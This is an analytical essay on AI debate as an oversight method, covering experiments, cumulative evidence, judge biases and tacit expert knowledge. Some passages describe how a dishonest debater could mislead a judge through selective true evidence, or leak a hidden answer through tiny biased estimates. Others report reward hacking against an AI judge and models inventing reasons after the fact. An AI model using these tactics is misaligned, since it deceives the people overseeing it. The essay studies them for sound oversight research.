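|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |

Pixels are cumulative evidence. No single pixel proves that a digit is a 5, none is necessary, and the judge weighs whichever pixels it sees. The experiment shows that opponents can choose useful evidence for a judge that can't see everything. It doesn't test recursion, because the debaters never break a claim into subclaims or narrow the dispute.

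Requiring the liar to commit to a digit made a large difference. If the image shows a 5 and the liar has said "8", the honest debater can choose three pixels that fit a 5 better than an 8, without having to rule out the other digits. Irving and colleagues played nine games for each image, one for each possible lie, and counted the image as a loss for honesty if even one lie succeeded.

Commitment also made the order of play less important. With six pixels and no commitment, the honest debater won 67.4% of the time when going first and 81.5% when going second. With commitment, these figures were 87.4% and 90.4%. By Kovařík and Carey's test, a smaller effect of order is a sign of a better debate.

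In most of the successful lies, the debater claimed that the digit was an 8 or a 9. A 5 was particularly easy to pass off as an 8, and a 4 as a 9. Irving and colleagues think this was because the debaters could reveal only lit pixels. A 5 looks much like an 8 with a piece missing, so the honest debater would have needed to show a dark pixel where the 8 has a stroke. A factory debate would have the same flaw if Bob could report the wells that contained solvent but not the ones that were clean.

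The experiment provides little evidence about longer arguments or human judges. It also doesn't show what happens when most of the evidence for the truth is in tiny pieces, since three pixels from each side were usually enough.

### A correct verdict from selected facts

Even if the judge reaches the right verdict, the choice of evidence can affect what else the judge comes to believe. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) gives the example of a debate about whether a bridge is unsafe. A debater who wants people to blame the damage on neglected maintenance can use only true statements to prove that the bridge is unsafe, but choose evidence that also points to poor maintenance.

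A cumulative case gives Alice many choices about which evidence to present. If any seven of twelve observations are enough to make the case, she can pick the seven that best serve some other purpose.

Holland and colleagues analyse the effect in doubly-efficient debate, the protocol in which Alice writes out the whole argument. In their version, Alice estimates a probability at each step and Bob can challenge an estimate that is too far off. Suppose she knows the answer to some other yes-or-no question, and shifts every estimate slightly up if the answer is yes and slightly down if it is no. If the shifts are small enough, an honest Bob almost never has grounds to challenge an estimate, and the verdict is nearly unaffected. But the record gradually reveals the hidden answer. The information it contains about that answer grows at least in proportion to the number of steps times the square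 of the shift, until the answer is fully revealed.

They propose letting Bob challenge the average of Alice's errors over a window of recent steps, which exposes a steady shift because honest errors tend to cancel. With a window of W steps, an honest Alice with a correct claim still wins at least 60% of the time. An Alice who shifts every estimate by 1/(d√W) or more, where d measures how precise the estimates have to be, wins less than 1% of the time. Shifts below 1/(16d) are safe from the ordinary challenge (their first theorem), so the window has to be longer than 256 steps to catch any of those. A longer window also gives the judge more work.

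The check catches numbers that Alice keeps pushing in one direction. It wouldn't catch her choosing seven true observations out of twelve, because all seven would be correct. Holland and colleagues also measure only how much the judge could learn about the hidden question, and learning about it may be harmless. For example, someone who hears that a bridge is unsafe might well want to know about its maintenance.

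### When does silence count as evidence?

The judge can treat Bob's silence like any other observation and give it a likelihood ratio.

Suppose records of a clean discharge can exist only if the factory is innocent, and that if it is, there is an 80% chance that Bob has them and shows them. His silence is then five times as likely if the factory is guilty as if it is innocent. But if an innocent factory would have such records only 10% of the time, the ratio is only about 1.1. The ratio is also low if Bob would usually have the records but would seldom have room to show them.

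So Bob's silence is strong evidence only if he would probably have found the missing evidence, would have gained by showing it, and had room to show it. Irving and colleagues describe a game that meets these conditions. Two people see a photograph of a cat or a dog and argue about which it is. Each may reveal one pixel to a judge who can't see the photograph. If Alice says a certain pixel is green and Bob knows it isn't, he can win by revealing that pixel. If he reveals nothing, he has in effect admitted that she is right.

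When Bob has used all his room, the judge can conclude much less. With independent evidence, a debater shows the strongest pieces, so nothing left out is stronger than the weakest piece shown. But many weak pieces could still add up to a stronger case, so the judge also has to know how many remain. In the opening example, Alice's weakest sign has a ratio of 1.1. If the judge knows that there are at most ten more signs, those signs can multiply the odds of guilt by at most 2.6, and the probability of guilt stays below 3%. If there could be 97 more, the probability could be as high as 99%.

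It is hard for a judge who is new to the subject to notice what has been left out. *Strategic Argumentation*, a study of persuasion when lying is impossible, gives the example of a patient who doesn't know which factors should matter in choosing a treatment. Her doctor may profit from one of the options. If she doesn't know to ask about side effects, she can't notice that the doctor has left one out.

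The judge can learn more from what a debater leaves out by fixing the order of the evidence beforehand. Glazer and Rubinstein describe a 1990 model by Michael Fishman and Kathleen Hagerty in which a speaker sees several equally good signals and can show only one. The best rule is to put the signals in a fixed order and treat showing the fourth as an admission that the first three were unfavourable. A judge could do the same with a hundred clinic records by numbering them at random and asking Alice for the first three that support her. If she shows numbers 1, 2 and 3, there are probably many more like them. If she shows numbers 31, 58 and 90, she has admitted that the other 87 records up to number 90 don't help her.

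## What do experiments and real disputes show?

There doesn't seem to be a published experiment that gives the same debaters a chain and a cumulative case for the same conclusion and measures how often a judge gets each one right. Such an experiment could help show whether recursive debate misjudges cumulative cases. The 2018 pixel experiment and the trials of scored argument trees used cumulative evidence, but the debaters never narrowed their dispute to one piece of it. The few tests of recursion used other kinds of argument.

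### Physics puzzles at OpenAI

In 2019, Barnes and colleagues began running debates between people, who took turns writing up to 350 characters of free text. The team planned to show the transcripts to many online workers and compare their verdicts with the guesses of people who had seen nothing, or only a single explanation. But online workers tend to rush, so the team switched to better judges who could talk to the debaters. Even smart, motivated judges who spent about an hour on a debate didn't reliably find the right answer, and this led to the recursive rules.

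The choice of puzzles limits what these debates can show about cumulative cases. The team wanted questions with no single decisive argument, where finding the answer meant "aggregating various strands of reasoning". But it avoided questions where a debater has evidence for an answer but can't explain it, because it didn't expect debate to work on them. One such question was about slinkies, the coiled-spring toys. Videos showed clearly what a slinky does, but none of the debaters could find a compelling explanation of why. Some of the factory evidence is similar. The easing of the illness during the strike is evidence that the solvent is to blame, even if no one can explain how it makes people ill.

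The team also told judges to assume that one debater was perfectly honest, and to rule against anyone they caught lying or misleading. It preferred this to having judges weigh the overall strength of each side's arguments, which can be much harder but is necessary in a cumulative case.

The honest arguments were fairly chain-like. Barnes and Christiano show two honest argument trees, each of which had about 30 statements with less than half of the tree written out. Suppose a full tree has 60 statements and the answer depends on all of them. If the judge is 99% sure of each statement, and the doubts are independent, the judge can be only about 55% sure of the answer.

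Checking one statement at the bottom of such a tree hardly helps the judge. Even where the debaters disagreed most, the honest one put the statement's probability at about 100% and the other at 96%, so finding it true favours the honest debater's figures by a factor of only 1.04. The judge would have to check more than 70 such statements, and find them all true, to favour the honest debater by 20 to 1.

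Barnes and Christiano show how an honest argument can fail in debate, but they don't report how often judges were right, so their debates don't establish how often this happens. The debates also apply only by analogy to conclusions that rest on many weak pieces of evidence.

### Training a prover and an estimator

Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, trained language models to play prover-estimator debate. They used QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about passages often several thousand words long. The main claim in each debate was that a particular answer was correct. The prover supplied subclaims, the estimator assigned them probabilities, and a stronger model, GPT-5 mini or Gemini 2.0 Flash, stood in for the judge at the end.

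Both debaters started as copies of a Llama model with one billion parameters, which is tiny by current standards. Neither learned much in up to 100 rounds of training. The estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%. The prover's average reward was mostly negative, and its behaviour barely changed from the untrained model's. Versions with three and eight billion parameters did no better, and training the larger one for 120 rounds took four days. In a sample debate from the three-billion version, the subclaims had little to do with the claims they were meant to support, and the estimator gave them all probabilities near 50%.

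Guan and Hou conclude that incentives that work in theory don't automatically produce the right behaviour in training. They call the failure structural rather than an artefact of scale, but their evidence doesn't settle which it is. The prover never changed its behaviour, so we learn little about what the rewards would have encouraged it to do, and Guan and Hou themselves list small models and shallow debates among the likely causes. They also describe comparisons with a model that answers directly and with ordinary recursive debate, but they publish no accuracy figures for either one or for the trained debaters.

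Guan and Hou's way of handling stability is a problem for anyone interested in cumulative cases. They asked the judging model about the last subclaim several times and took the majority answer. This reduces random error in that one answer, although the model can make the same mistake each time. It doesn't make a 100-step chain less fragile, because only the last step is rechecked. Guan and Hou didn't measure how sensitive their arguments were, so we can't tell from their trial whether a cumulative case would have done better.

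Other trials in 2026 found some benefit from debate. Several compared it with consultancy, where a single AI system argues to the judge without an opponent. *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) found that debate did better once the judge was above a certain level of ability. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* reports that when a single model was trained on an AI judge's approval, the judge's scores kept rising while the model's accuracy on mathematics peaked and then fell. Training two models to debate reduced the problem. In *Debate with self-play best-of-N optimization*, adding rounds made a judge harder to fool. These results are encouraging for debate in general, but the tasks were mathematics, logic and code, where one wrong step usually ruins the answer.

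### Letting the debaters change their minds

*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested a method without the last-round rule. Two models that disagree about a question look for the premise or step that divides them, called the crux. After discussing it, each decides whether to keep its own answer or adopt the other's. They repeat this until they agree, up to five times, and then a weaker model gives the verdict.

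A model can therefore concede the crux and keep its answer, as an investigator with eleven other good observations should.

Jiang and colleagues used 620 expert-level multiple-choice questions that exactly one of the two models had first answered correctly. They compared their method with showing the judge two independent reports, and with an ordinary debate in which each model had to defend its first answer for five turns.

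| Percentage correct | GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 | GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 Thinking | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 19.2 | 19.9 | 19.6 |
| Debate | 52.2 | 46.3 | 49.2 |
| Two independent reports | 59.3 | 54.6 | 57.0 |
| Disagreement resolution | 56.5 | 67.6 | 62.1 |
| The better of the two models | 64.4 | 64.9 | 64.6 |

The debates helped the judge no more than tossing a coin between the two answers, which would be right half the time. Disagreement resolution did better on average, but slightly worse than always trusting the stronger model. With GPT-4o and Claude, it also did worse than the two independent reports.

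The judge contributed very little. The models agreed on at least 96% of the questions, and in one set of results the judge accepted 605 of 607 agreed answers. Most of the wrong verdicts therefore came from models that had persuaded each other of a wrong answer. Jiang and colleagues assume that both models are honest, and they say their method is as vulnerable as debate to a dishonest one. With stronger judges, debate scored about three points higher than disagreement resolution.

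The result is weak evidence against recursive debate, because the debates in the experiment weren't recursive. Of the two methods, only disagreement resolution narrowed the dispute. This suggests that finding a crux can help if the models then reconsider the whole question, but nobody sorted the questions by whether their answers rested on a chain of reasoning or on many separate pieces of evidence.

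### Judges who average the evidence

A cumulative case works only if the judge lets each small piece of evidence add something, and people often don't. In 1981 the psychologists Nisbett, Zukier and Lemley described the dilution effect, in which people make less extreme predictions from an informative fact about someone when they also hear irrelevant facts. In 2011 Fernbach, Darlow and Sloman reported another mistake, the weak evidence effect. People who heard one weak reason to expect an outcome thought it less likely than people who heard no reason did, even though people who rated the reason separately found it supportive.

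Dilution can happen when a judge averages the evidence instead of adding it up. Suppose Alice has an observation with a likelihood ratio of 16, which doubles the odds four times. Bob then adds three irrelevant facts, which don't change the odds. The total is still four doublings, but the average of the four items is one doubling, so a judge who averages would treat Alice's evidence as if its ratio were 2.

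Such a judge could never accept the factory case. Each of the twelve observations would double the odds on its own, so the average is also one doubling, and the odds would rise only from 1:100 to 2:100 however many observations there were. If Alice had one strong observation and eleven weak ones, she would do best to hide the weak ones.

Fernbach and colleagues instead think the weak evidence effect occurs because people focus on the weak reason they are given and forget the other ways the outcome could happen. For their experiments, they ruled out a more rational explanation, that people who hear a weak reason infer that there is no stronger one. In a debate with a length limit, though, that inference is often correct.

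Recursion may protect the judge from both mistakes, because in the last round the judge doesn't have to say how much a piece of evidence adds to the case. The mistakes matter more when the debaters argue about how to weigh the evidence, or when the judge sees the whole case at once.

Irrelevant material also affects language models' answers. *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2023) found that adding irrelevant sentences to school arithmetic problems made the models of the time much less accurate. Telling the models to ignore irrelevant information helped. *From Evidence to Belief* (2025) found that irrelevant passages from the same field as the question changed a model's confidence and accuracy more than irrelevant passages from an unrelated field. This is a problem for debate, because a dishonest debater would choose irrelevant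 facts that sound relevant.

*When to Stop Asking* (2026) comes closest to a test of dilution. Researchers asked models whether medical cases contained enough information to settle a question, then added about eight tokens of irrelevant text on average. The added text made all five models less inclined to call a case settled when they answered without reasoning first. Reasoning greatly reduced this effect, but it persisted in some settings. Claude Opus 4.5 still showed it when the researchers padded the cases to two or four times their original length.

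Adding a relevant fact had the opposite effect, making the models more inclined to call the case settled even when the correct answer hadn't changed. Reasoning did not remove this tendency. The researchers suggest that models treat the amount of relevant information as a sign that there is enough of it. A judge with this tendency might be too easily persuaded by a long list of observations.

*Can LLMs Value the Right Evidence?* (2026) studies diagnosis in which evidence arrives one piece at a time. The researchers repeated a piece of clinical evidence in one version and added irrelevant text in the other. Neither addition gives a doctor new information, but the model's next response differed between the two versions in 5.5% to 34.4% of comparisons, depending on the setting. This doesn't establish that repetition makes a model more confident, since the irrelevant text may have caused some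 of the differences.

The same researchers inserted misleading evidence for a wrong diagnosis. Strong misleading evidence lowered final accuracy by up to 26.7 percentage points more than weak misleading evidence did, and the extra belief in the wrong diagnosis remained after all the original evidence had arrived. Some of this lasting effect is reasonable, because if a false test result has a likelihood ratio of 10 and nobody exposes it, a perfect reasoner's odds will also stay ten times too high. Debate could help, because an opponent who refutes one influential piece of evidence corrects the odds.

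These tests concern the weighing of evidence directly, but none of them includes a debate.

### The Rootclaim debate

Rootclaim, an organisation backed by the entrepreneur Saar Wilf, tries to settle controversial questions by estimating likelihood ratios and multiplying them. It concluded that COVID-19 came from a laboratory and offered to bet $100,000 on it. Peter Miller, who thought the virus had passed naturally from animals to people, took the bet. According to *Did CoViD-19 come from a lab?*, the two sides agreed on two judges and three sessions, and each judge could choose either origin or remain undecided.

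Astral Codex Ten reports that one judge had a background in bacteriology and immunology and the other in mathematical virology. Each received $5,000 for about 100 hours of work. Both decided in Miller's favour.

The dispute between Rootclaim and Miller was a real case built on many pieces of evidence, and the judges heard all of them without narrowing the dispute to one. Rootclaim and Miller calculated very different results, and they disagreed mainly about how much each piece of evidence should count.

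Wilf (2024), in *Rootclaim's COVID-19 Origins debate results*, blames the result on how the judges handled those numbers. He says Rootclaim gave its opponent's explanations the benefit of the doubt, so it never used extreme likelihood ratios, whereas Miller did. When the judges couldn't decide between the two sides' estimates, he says, they chose values in between, which favoured Miller.

A simple example shows how this could happen. Suppose each side has five independent pieces of evidence, all with a true likelihood ratio of 10, so the evidence is evenly balanced. The cautious side reports a ratio of 10 for every piece. The bold side reports 10 for its opponent's pieces but 1,000 for its own. A judge who averages the two sides' figures on a logarithmic scale gives each of the bold side's pieces a ratio of 100 and ends up at 100,000 to 1 for the bold side.

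There is reason to doubt that this decided the bet. Wilf lost, so he isn't a neutral source on why. Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Comments On The Lab Leak Debate* says that some very extreme odds the blog had attributed to Miller were "100% trolling", and apologises for presenting them badly. Judges who realised that these odds were a joke would have had no reason to average them with anything.

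Still, the bet gave neither side a reason to state modest numbers, since both were trying to win the judges' verdict. A scoring rule like Barnes and Christiano's couldn't have helped, because nobody could look up the answer. For the same reason, the debate can't show whether weighing all the evidence together leads to the truth.

In the continuing dispute, Weissman (2026) argues that many signs point to the virus having spread widely before the first cases connected with the Huanan seafood market in Wuhan. On this view, the first infections almost certainly happened elsewhere unless all these signs are spurious. If the signs are independent, like Justice Deane's two hundred matters, the argument has an enormous margin for error. But some of them share sources. Weissman cites a 2021 paper that said cases from early December had no connection to the market. That paper relied on one in *Nature*,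 which relied on earlier work by other Chinese research groups. If the earlier work was wrong, all of these papers could be wrong.

### How much can one question settle?

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how people make predictions, tried to measure how much a single crux matters in a large disagreement. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes the study, which brought together 22 people in April and May 2023. Eleven were sceptics, mostly "superforecasters" with strong records of prediction, and eleven were experts worried about AI. The question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse from which humanity wouldn't recover.

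The participants spent eight weeks reading, forecasting and arguing. The median sceptic put in 80 hours and the median concerned participant 31. The sceptics' median probability went from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's from 25% to 20%. This small movement wasn't all due to the discussion, since three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates credited the attention that policymakers and the public had given to AI risk since the release of GPT-4. Poor understanding doesn't seem to explain the continued disagreement, since the groups could summarise each other's arguments well.

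Participants also looked for questions that would have an answer by 2030 and might change their minds. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Rosenberg and colleagues expected the answer to narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to 21.48, or by about 5%.

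Expected narrowing is a peculiar measure, so we can't conclude from it that each piece of evidence explains only a twentieth of the disagreement. Suppose one person puts the risk at 25% and another at 1%, and both think the test has a 20% chance of finding the dangerous abilities.

| | Worried person | Sceptic | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 25% | 1% | 24 points |
| If the test finds them (20% chance) | 45% | 4.2% | 40.8 points |
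| If it doesn't (80% chance) | 20% | 0.2% | 19.8 points |

The answer would change both people's minds a good deal, and the sceptic's probability would either quadruple or fall by four fifths. But the average gap between them would still be 24 points (0.2 × 40.8 + 0.8 × 19.8). Each person's current probability has to equal the average of what it might become, so a question can shrink the gap on average only if the two people also disagree about how likely each answer is.

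The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* argues that if one question could be expected to remove much of a disagreement, the two sides would probably disagree less already. So the 5% figure is a poor guide to how much a piece of evidence is worth to either side.

Rosenberg and colleagues' other measure, which is more useful here, compares how informative each question is with how informative it would be to ask an oracle whether AI had caused a catastrophe. For at least half of the participants in each group, some question was at least 5–10% as informative as the oracle. In their example, a sceptic thinks a catastrophe has a 1% chance of happening and a certain event has a 20% chance. The sceptic's 1% would rise to 3.37% if the event happened and fall to 0.41% if it didn't, so the event has a likelihood ratio of about 3.5.

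Four pieces of evidence like that, if they were independent, would take the median sceptic from 0.12% to about 15%, and a fifth would take them to 37%, well above the concerned group's median. But the institute expects the questions to be correlated, and it didn't ask how. For example, an AI system that METR finds to be seeking power is more likely to exist in a world where AI can already write and deploy other AI. So nobody can say how far the sceptics would move if several of these events happened.

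The search for questions can probably improve. McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues interviewed 21 AI experts and three superforecasters for a related study, *Conditional Trees*, and produced 75 questions. These were about nine times as informative as comparison questions from forecasting platforms.

The two groups also had different cruxes. The concerned participants mostly cared about whether researchers could make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. The sceptics cared more about lethal technologies and real demonstrations of AI seeking power. A recursive debate focused on one of these questions might satisfy one group but not the other. Both groups found it highly informative whether their own peers changed their minds, which suggests that some of what they relied on was hard to list as separate pieces of evidence.

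The two groups also disagreed about whose conclusion depended on a chain of steps. Rosenberg and colleagues write that the sceptics distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps, while the concerned group gave such arguments more weight. But a reader commenting on the institute's summary pointed out that the concerned group began its account of its own position with the claim that "non-extinction requires many things to go right". On that view, survival is the conclusion that depends on every step. If a catastrophe requires five steps and each has a 50% chance of happening, the risk is about 3%. If survival requires five things to go right and each has a 90% chance, the risk is about 41%.

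## Can recursion reach knowledge that comes from experience and cannot be itemised?

Suppose a physician examines the people who fell ill near the factory and says that a solvent poisoned them. She has treated poisonings and stomach infections for thirty years, and to her these patients look like the poisonings. If Bob asks why, she can mention their colour and the way they move, but some infected patients look like that too. She can't say what distinguishes the two groups, and she remembers only a few of the cases from which she learned to tell them apart.

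An experienced clinician's judgment is an extreme case of a conclusion that rests on many weak pieces of evidence. Thousands of past patients each contributed a little to it, and she would judge the same way if she had missed any one of them. But she can't list those patients as subclaims, so Bob, the opposing debater, has nothing to dispute.

### Two ways of knowing

Barnes and Christiano hypothesised that there are broadly two ways to know something. One is step-by-step reasoning, as in logic or computation. The other is learning from data and generalising, as when someone recognises a pattern. In their view, debate verifies things in the first way. The OpenAI project had already set aside the slinky puzzle, in which the debaters could rely only on videos.

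The same belief can have both kinds of support. Barnes and Christiano thought it plausible that much of what an AI model knows is supported by a long argument that a person could follow step by step, even if the model reached it by a shortcut. The physician's diagnosis might follow from what the solvent does to nerves and skin. But she would have to build that argument from scratch, and she may be much worse at toxicology than at diagnosis. Barnes and Christiano believed experts are often justified in being 90% confident even when they couldn't, in a reasonable time, write an argument for that confidence that a layperson could check.

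Experts also learn from experience which arguments to distrust. A commenter on Barnes and Christiano's update imagines a physicist who has done many problems and feels that one approach will get messy and another will be cleaner. That feeling may be good evidence that the opponent's argument is obfuscated, but the physicist can't easily justify it to a judge. So this kind of knowledge matters even when the dispute is about a chain of reasoning.

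### Checking the record instead of the reasons

In a podcast interview with Filan (2021), Barnes explained how a recursive debate would deal with a heuristic that a model relies on because it worked throughout training. One debater states the heuristic's success rate on each half of the training data. The other disputes one of those figures, and they split that half again. With a million examples, twenty rounds would lead them to a single example. But the debaters would have to know the success rate for every half, quarter, eighth and so on, and an efficient model discards that information. Barnes called it completely unreasonable to expect them to debate this well.

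The debaters need all those figures only if the judge wants an exact success rate. The claim that a heuristic is usually right is a cumulative case with a large margin, so random checks work well on it. If the heuristic is right 90% of the time, a random sample of 400 examples will usually give a rate within three percentage points of that, whether the full set contains a million examples or a billion.

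The judge could test the physician in the same way, without learning what she sees in the patients. A hospital shows her 200 old cases, 100 solvent poisonings and 100 infections, and hides the diagnoses. If she says "poisoning" for 80 of the poisonings and 20 of the infections, a verdict of poisoning from her has a likelihood ratio of 4. If infection is the only other explanation for the illness in the town, that verdict multiplies the odds that the factory is to blame by 4, as much as two of the twelve observations combined.

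This turns a hunch into an ordinary piece of evidence only if the test cases resemble the present one, have known outcomes, and are new to her, since anyone does well on cases they learned from. If she knows that her patients drink from the river, her opinion may partly repeat the observation about river drinkers, so the hospital should hide their addresses too. The work also grows with the number of heuristics. A conclusion that depends on fifty separate heuristics would need 20,000 checks at 400 each.

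Barnes didn't think a change to the rules of debate would solve the problem. She and Christiano looked instead to a method called imitative generalisation. Roughly, an AI system searches for written guidance that would help people predict the known examples, and people (or models imitating them) then apply that guidance to new cases. This would help with the physician only if somebody could write down what she has learned from experience.

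She told Filan that AI debaters might have less trouble with this than people do. People may forget their reasons because they have had little use for them, whereas debate rewards a model for explaining itself. This reward could lead models to reason in ways they can later report, but it could also teach them to make up good reasons for conclusions they reached in some other way. A judge who sees only the reasons would have trouble telling which had happened.

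### What even a full argument tree would miss

In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) suggest that recursion may not reach knowledge that comes from experience and cannot be itemised, which would leave a gap in their safety case. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe to use in a particular setting. Theirs is for an AI system that does research inside an AI company and learns honesty through debate training. They list "defeaters", or reasons why a step in the safety case might fail.

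Debate is supposed to reach the same answers as an ideal procedure that would be impossible to run in practice. The ideal procedure produces every possible argument and counterargument and has a judge rule at the end of every branch, while debate follows a single branch. Matching the ideal procedure is useful only if its answers are true. Buhl and colleagues doubt that they always would be, because some truths may be knowable only through heuristics learned from many examples. They think this is especially likely in AI research, where a researcher's taste in problems may be hard to defend by deduction.

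Better debaters wouldn't fix this, because the full tree doesn't contain the argument either. Buhl and colleagues separately mention a milder difficulty, in which the argument exists but translating a heuristic into deductive steps takes a very large tree. More computing power might help with that.

They describe the missing truths as a limit on which questions debate can answer, and they worry more about false claims that have compelling arguments. But the two problems can occur together. An experienced researcher may sense that an experiment will mislead people but be unable to say why. An opponent with a neat argument for running it may then win, leaving the judge with a wrong answer rather than no answer. In the forum version of the sketch, UK AISI, the British government institute behind this work, leaves open how many questions in AI research will be hard to answer by deduction.

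### What cross-examination can settle

Buhl and colleagues worry about false claims, including arguments that use one word in two senses. A judge who sees only the end of one branch may not notice the change in meaning. Buhl and colleagues say cross-examination, the 2019 rule that lets a debater question an earlier copy of the opponent, prevents this trick, but prover-estimator debate does not. They hope a future protocol will combine the two.

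Barnes's example is a version of the ice cube puzzle with an iceberg. A dishonest debater uses "the iceberg" to mean the ice and its air bubble in one part of the argument, but the ice alone in another. Each part looks fine by itself. The earlier copy can't tell which meaning will help, so it has to choose one or answer at random. If it chooses one, the opponent disputes the part that is false under that meaning, as with the word "between" in the debate about primes. If it answers at random, the opponent asks several times and shows the judge the contradiction. With two meanings and five questions, the answers will conflict about 94% of the time.

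The opponent has to predict what the copy will say before choosing which part to dispute. Barnes expected this to be possible because the debaters would be two copies of one model and share its internal computations.

Cross-examination can make the physician's claim more precise. If she says that the patients "look poisoned", Bob can ask whether she means by a solvent or by bad food. The hospital then also knows what to test her on. But the judge still can't tell whether she is right, because a dishonest physician can say that the patients look like the infections she has seen just as consistently as an honest one says that they look like the poisonings.

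### The perpetual motion machine

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, and a forum user called bhauth argued about a similar case. An inventor has a box that supposedly produces electricity forever, and the boss of a company believes that it does. An engineer tells the boss that perpetual motion machines are impossible, but the boss doesn't know the concept or why such machines can't work. The inventor plugs something in, it runs, and the boss is impressed.

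Shah replied that the engineer could break the argument down:

1. Energy can't be created or destroyed, only changed from one form to another.
2. Electricity is a form of energy.
3. The box has no infinite source of energy.
4. Together, these imply that the box can't produce electricity forever.

The inventor has to dispute at least one of these claims. If the inventor disputes the first, the engineer breaks it down again: physicists have tested the principle many times, the confirming results outweigh the others, scientists overwhelmingly accept the principle, theory supports it, and all this justifies great confidence. The debate again continues with only one of these claims. Shah stressed that the boss never has to understand the rest, because debate is supposed to let a judge supervise claims without understanding them.

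Bhauth answered that nobody can derive a general law from a practical number of experiments without abstractions such as potential energy and entropy, which the boss lacks. Without them, the boss would have to consider every type of machine separately. Random checks wouldn't help either. The inventor could point to the sun as something that has produced energy for as long as anyone can tell, and a boss without the right concepts would see it as a successful example.

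Shah is right about the demonstration with the plug. A box with a hidden battery would also run an appliance for a while, so the demonstration has a likelihood ratio of about 1 between an endless supply and a battery. The boss can understand that without any physics. Shah's breakdown of the first claim is also a good example of how recursion can use other people's experience. Physicists have written down their tests and argued about them for generations, so the boss can look up what they concluded. But the case for the law is cumulative, so the boss would learn very little about it by confirming one test.

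Bhauth's objection is stronger when there is no authority to consult, as when an AI system knows things that no human expert does. Shah thought a larger debate could probably still work, but he couldn't say in detail how it would go. The example of the sun also shows that random checks assume both sides and the judge agree on what counts as a case. However, Bhauth goes too far in wanting to assume that nobody can explain the concepts to the judge at all, because hardly any method of supervision would work under that assumption.

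Shah didn't expect gaps that large, at least if the judge had unlimited time and explanation, and he wanted to keep the gap between judge and debaters small. Bhauth thought gaps that large already exist between people. Real judges will have much less time than Shah assumed.

Shah also suggested cross-examining the inventor. In an AI debate, the inventor and the engineer are the same model, so a copy of the inventor might admit in another context that perpetual motion is impossible. Bhauth asked why anyone would need a debate if they could just ask an honest copy. Shah replied that nobody has to assume honesty, because penalising inconsistency gives honest debaters an advantage, and training should therefore encourage honesty.

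That advantage depends on how many other claims the debater must make to stay consistent with the lie. An inventor who consistently denies that energy is conserved will also make wrong predictions about batteries, engines and falling weights, and the boss can check some of those. A physician who falsely says that one group of patients looks infected has to make almost no other claims to stay consistent. So cross-examination works better on general laws than on an expert's judgment about a single case.

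### Is it enough that bad arguments have answers?

Shah's breakdown relies on what researchers call factored cognition, the idea that good answers to hard questions can come from answers to smaller ones. Abram Demski, in *Debate Minus Factored Cognition*, tries to defend debate without it. A good claim then doesn't need to have checkable parts, as long as people can explain what is wrong with the bad ones. Demski calls such an explanation a defeater. With the assumptions that came out in the comments, the argument needs four premises:

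1. If a proposal is bad enough, there is an explanation of why that would convince a person.
2. If an argument is bad, there is likewise an explanation of why, even when the argument is itself an objection to something else.
3. The debaters can find these explanations.
4. Good arguments don't have equally convincing false objections, or at least those are harder to find.

Stuart Armstrong suggested the first premise, that there are no "indescribable hellworlds", meaning terrible outcomes whose badness nobody could explain to us.

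In Demski's version of the game, the judge rates each new statement as though nobody will answer it. A debater gets 1 point for what looks like a decisive objection, and the opponent loses 2. If the opponent has a probability p of refuting a false objection, the debater who makes it gets 1 − 2p on average, ignoring later replies. So lying gains points on average only if the opponent refutes the objection less than half the time. If the penalty were 1 point, the average would be 1 − p, which is never negative, so a beaten debater would always do at least as well by lying as by conceding.

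The fourth premise is the weakest. Shah pointed out that if every argument has a convincing objection, nothing in the game distinguishes honest players from dishonest ones. The first player could lie, and the second might not object for fear that a false reply would defeat an honest objection. Demski largely accepted this and supposes that a clever enough opponent could find an objection to any claim, but hopes that false objections are much harder to find than honest ones.

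Bob can easily find a false objection to the physician's judgment. He can say that she can't give her reasons, and this objection sounds equally good whether she is right or wrong. The game therefore suits her judgment less well than it first seems to, when all one considers is that she can state the judgment without breaking it down.

The second premise also looks doubtful in her case. Suppose another physician falsely reports that the patients look infected. The report may have no flaw except that it is false, and the first physician may be the only person who can tell, by looking. Demski defends these premises by arguing that it is hard to see what it would mean for something to violate our values, or for an argument to be bad, if nobody could explain how. That is fairly persuasive about values, but the second physician's report is false because there is solvent in the patients' blood,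 whether or not anyone can explain how to see it. A poor test record would give Bob an argument against the second physician, so Demski's argument depends on the same records as before.

### Learning what the judge will accept

In *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) think that AI systems will surpass people more through what they have learned about the world than through computing power. They suggest that AlphaFold, which predicts protein shapes, does well on a seemingly intractable problem because it has learned something about the proteins that nature produces. They therefore study debate as a way of learning.

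In their model, two debaters face a long series of yes-or-no questions. One proposes an answer, both present arguments, and the judge says which answer the debate supports. Nobody tells the debaters the true answers, and they have to work out from the verdicts which arguments the judge will accept.

Lechner and colleagues prove exactly how many wrong answers the best pair of cooperating debaters can be forced to give, if the judge is reliable and the debaters don't randomise. They call this number the debate learning dimension. To calculate it, they draw a tree of every possible sequence of answers, arguments and verdicts, and work out how many mistakes the worst series of questions can force. If there is no upper limit, no such pair can guarantee that its mistakes will stay below any fixed number.

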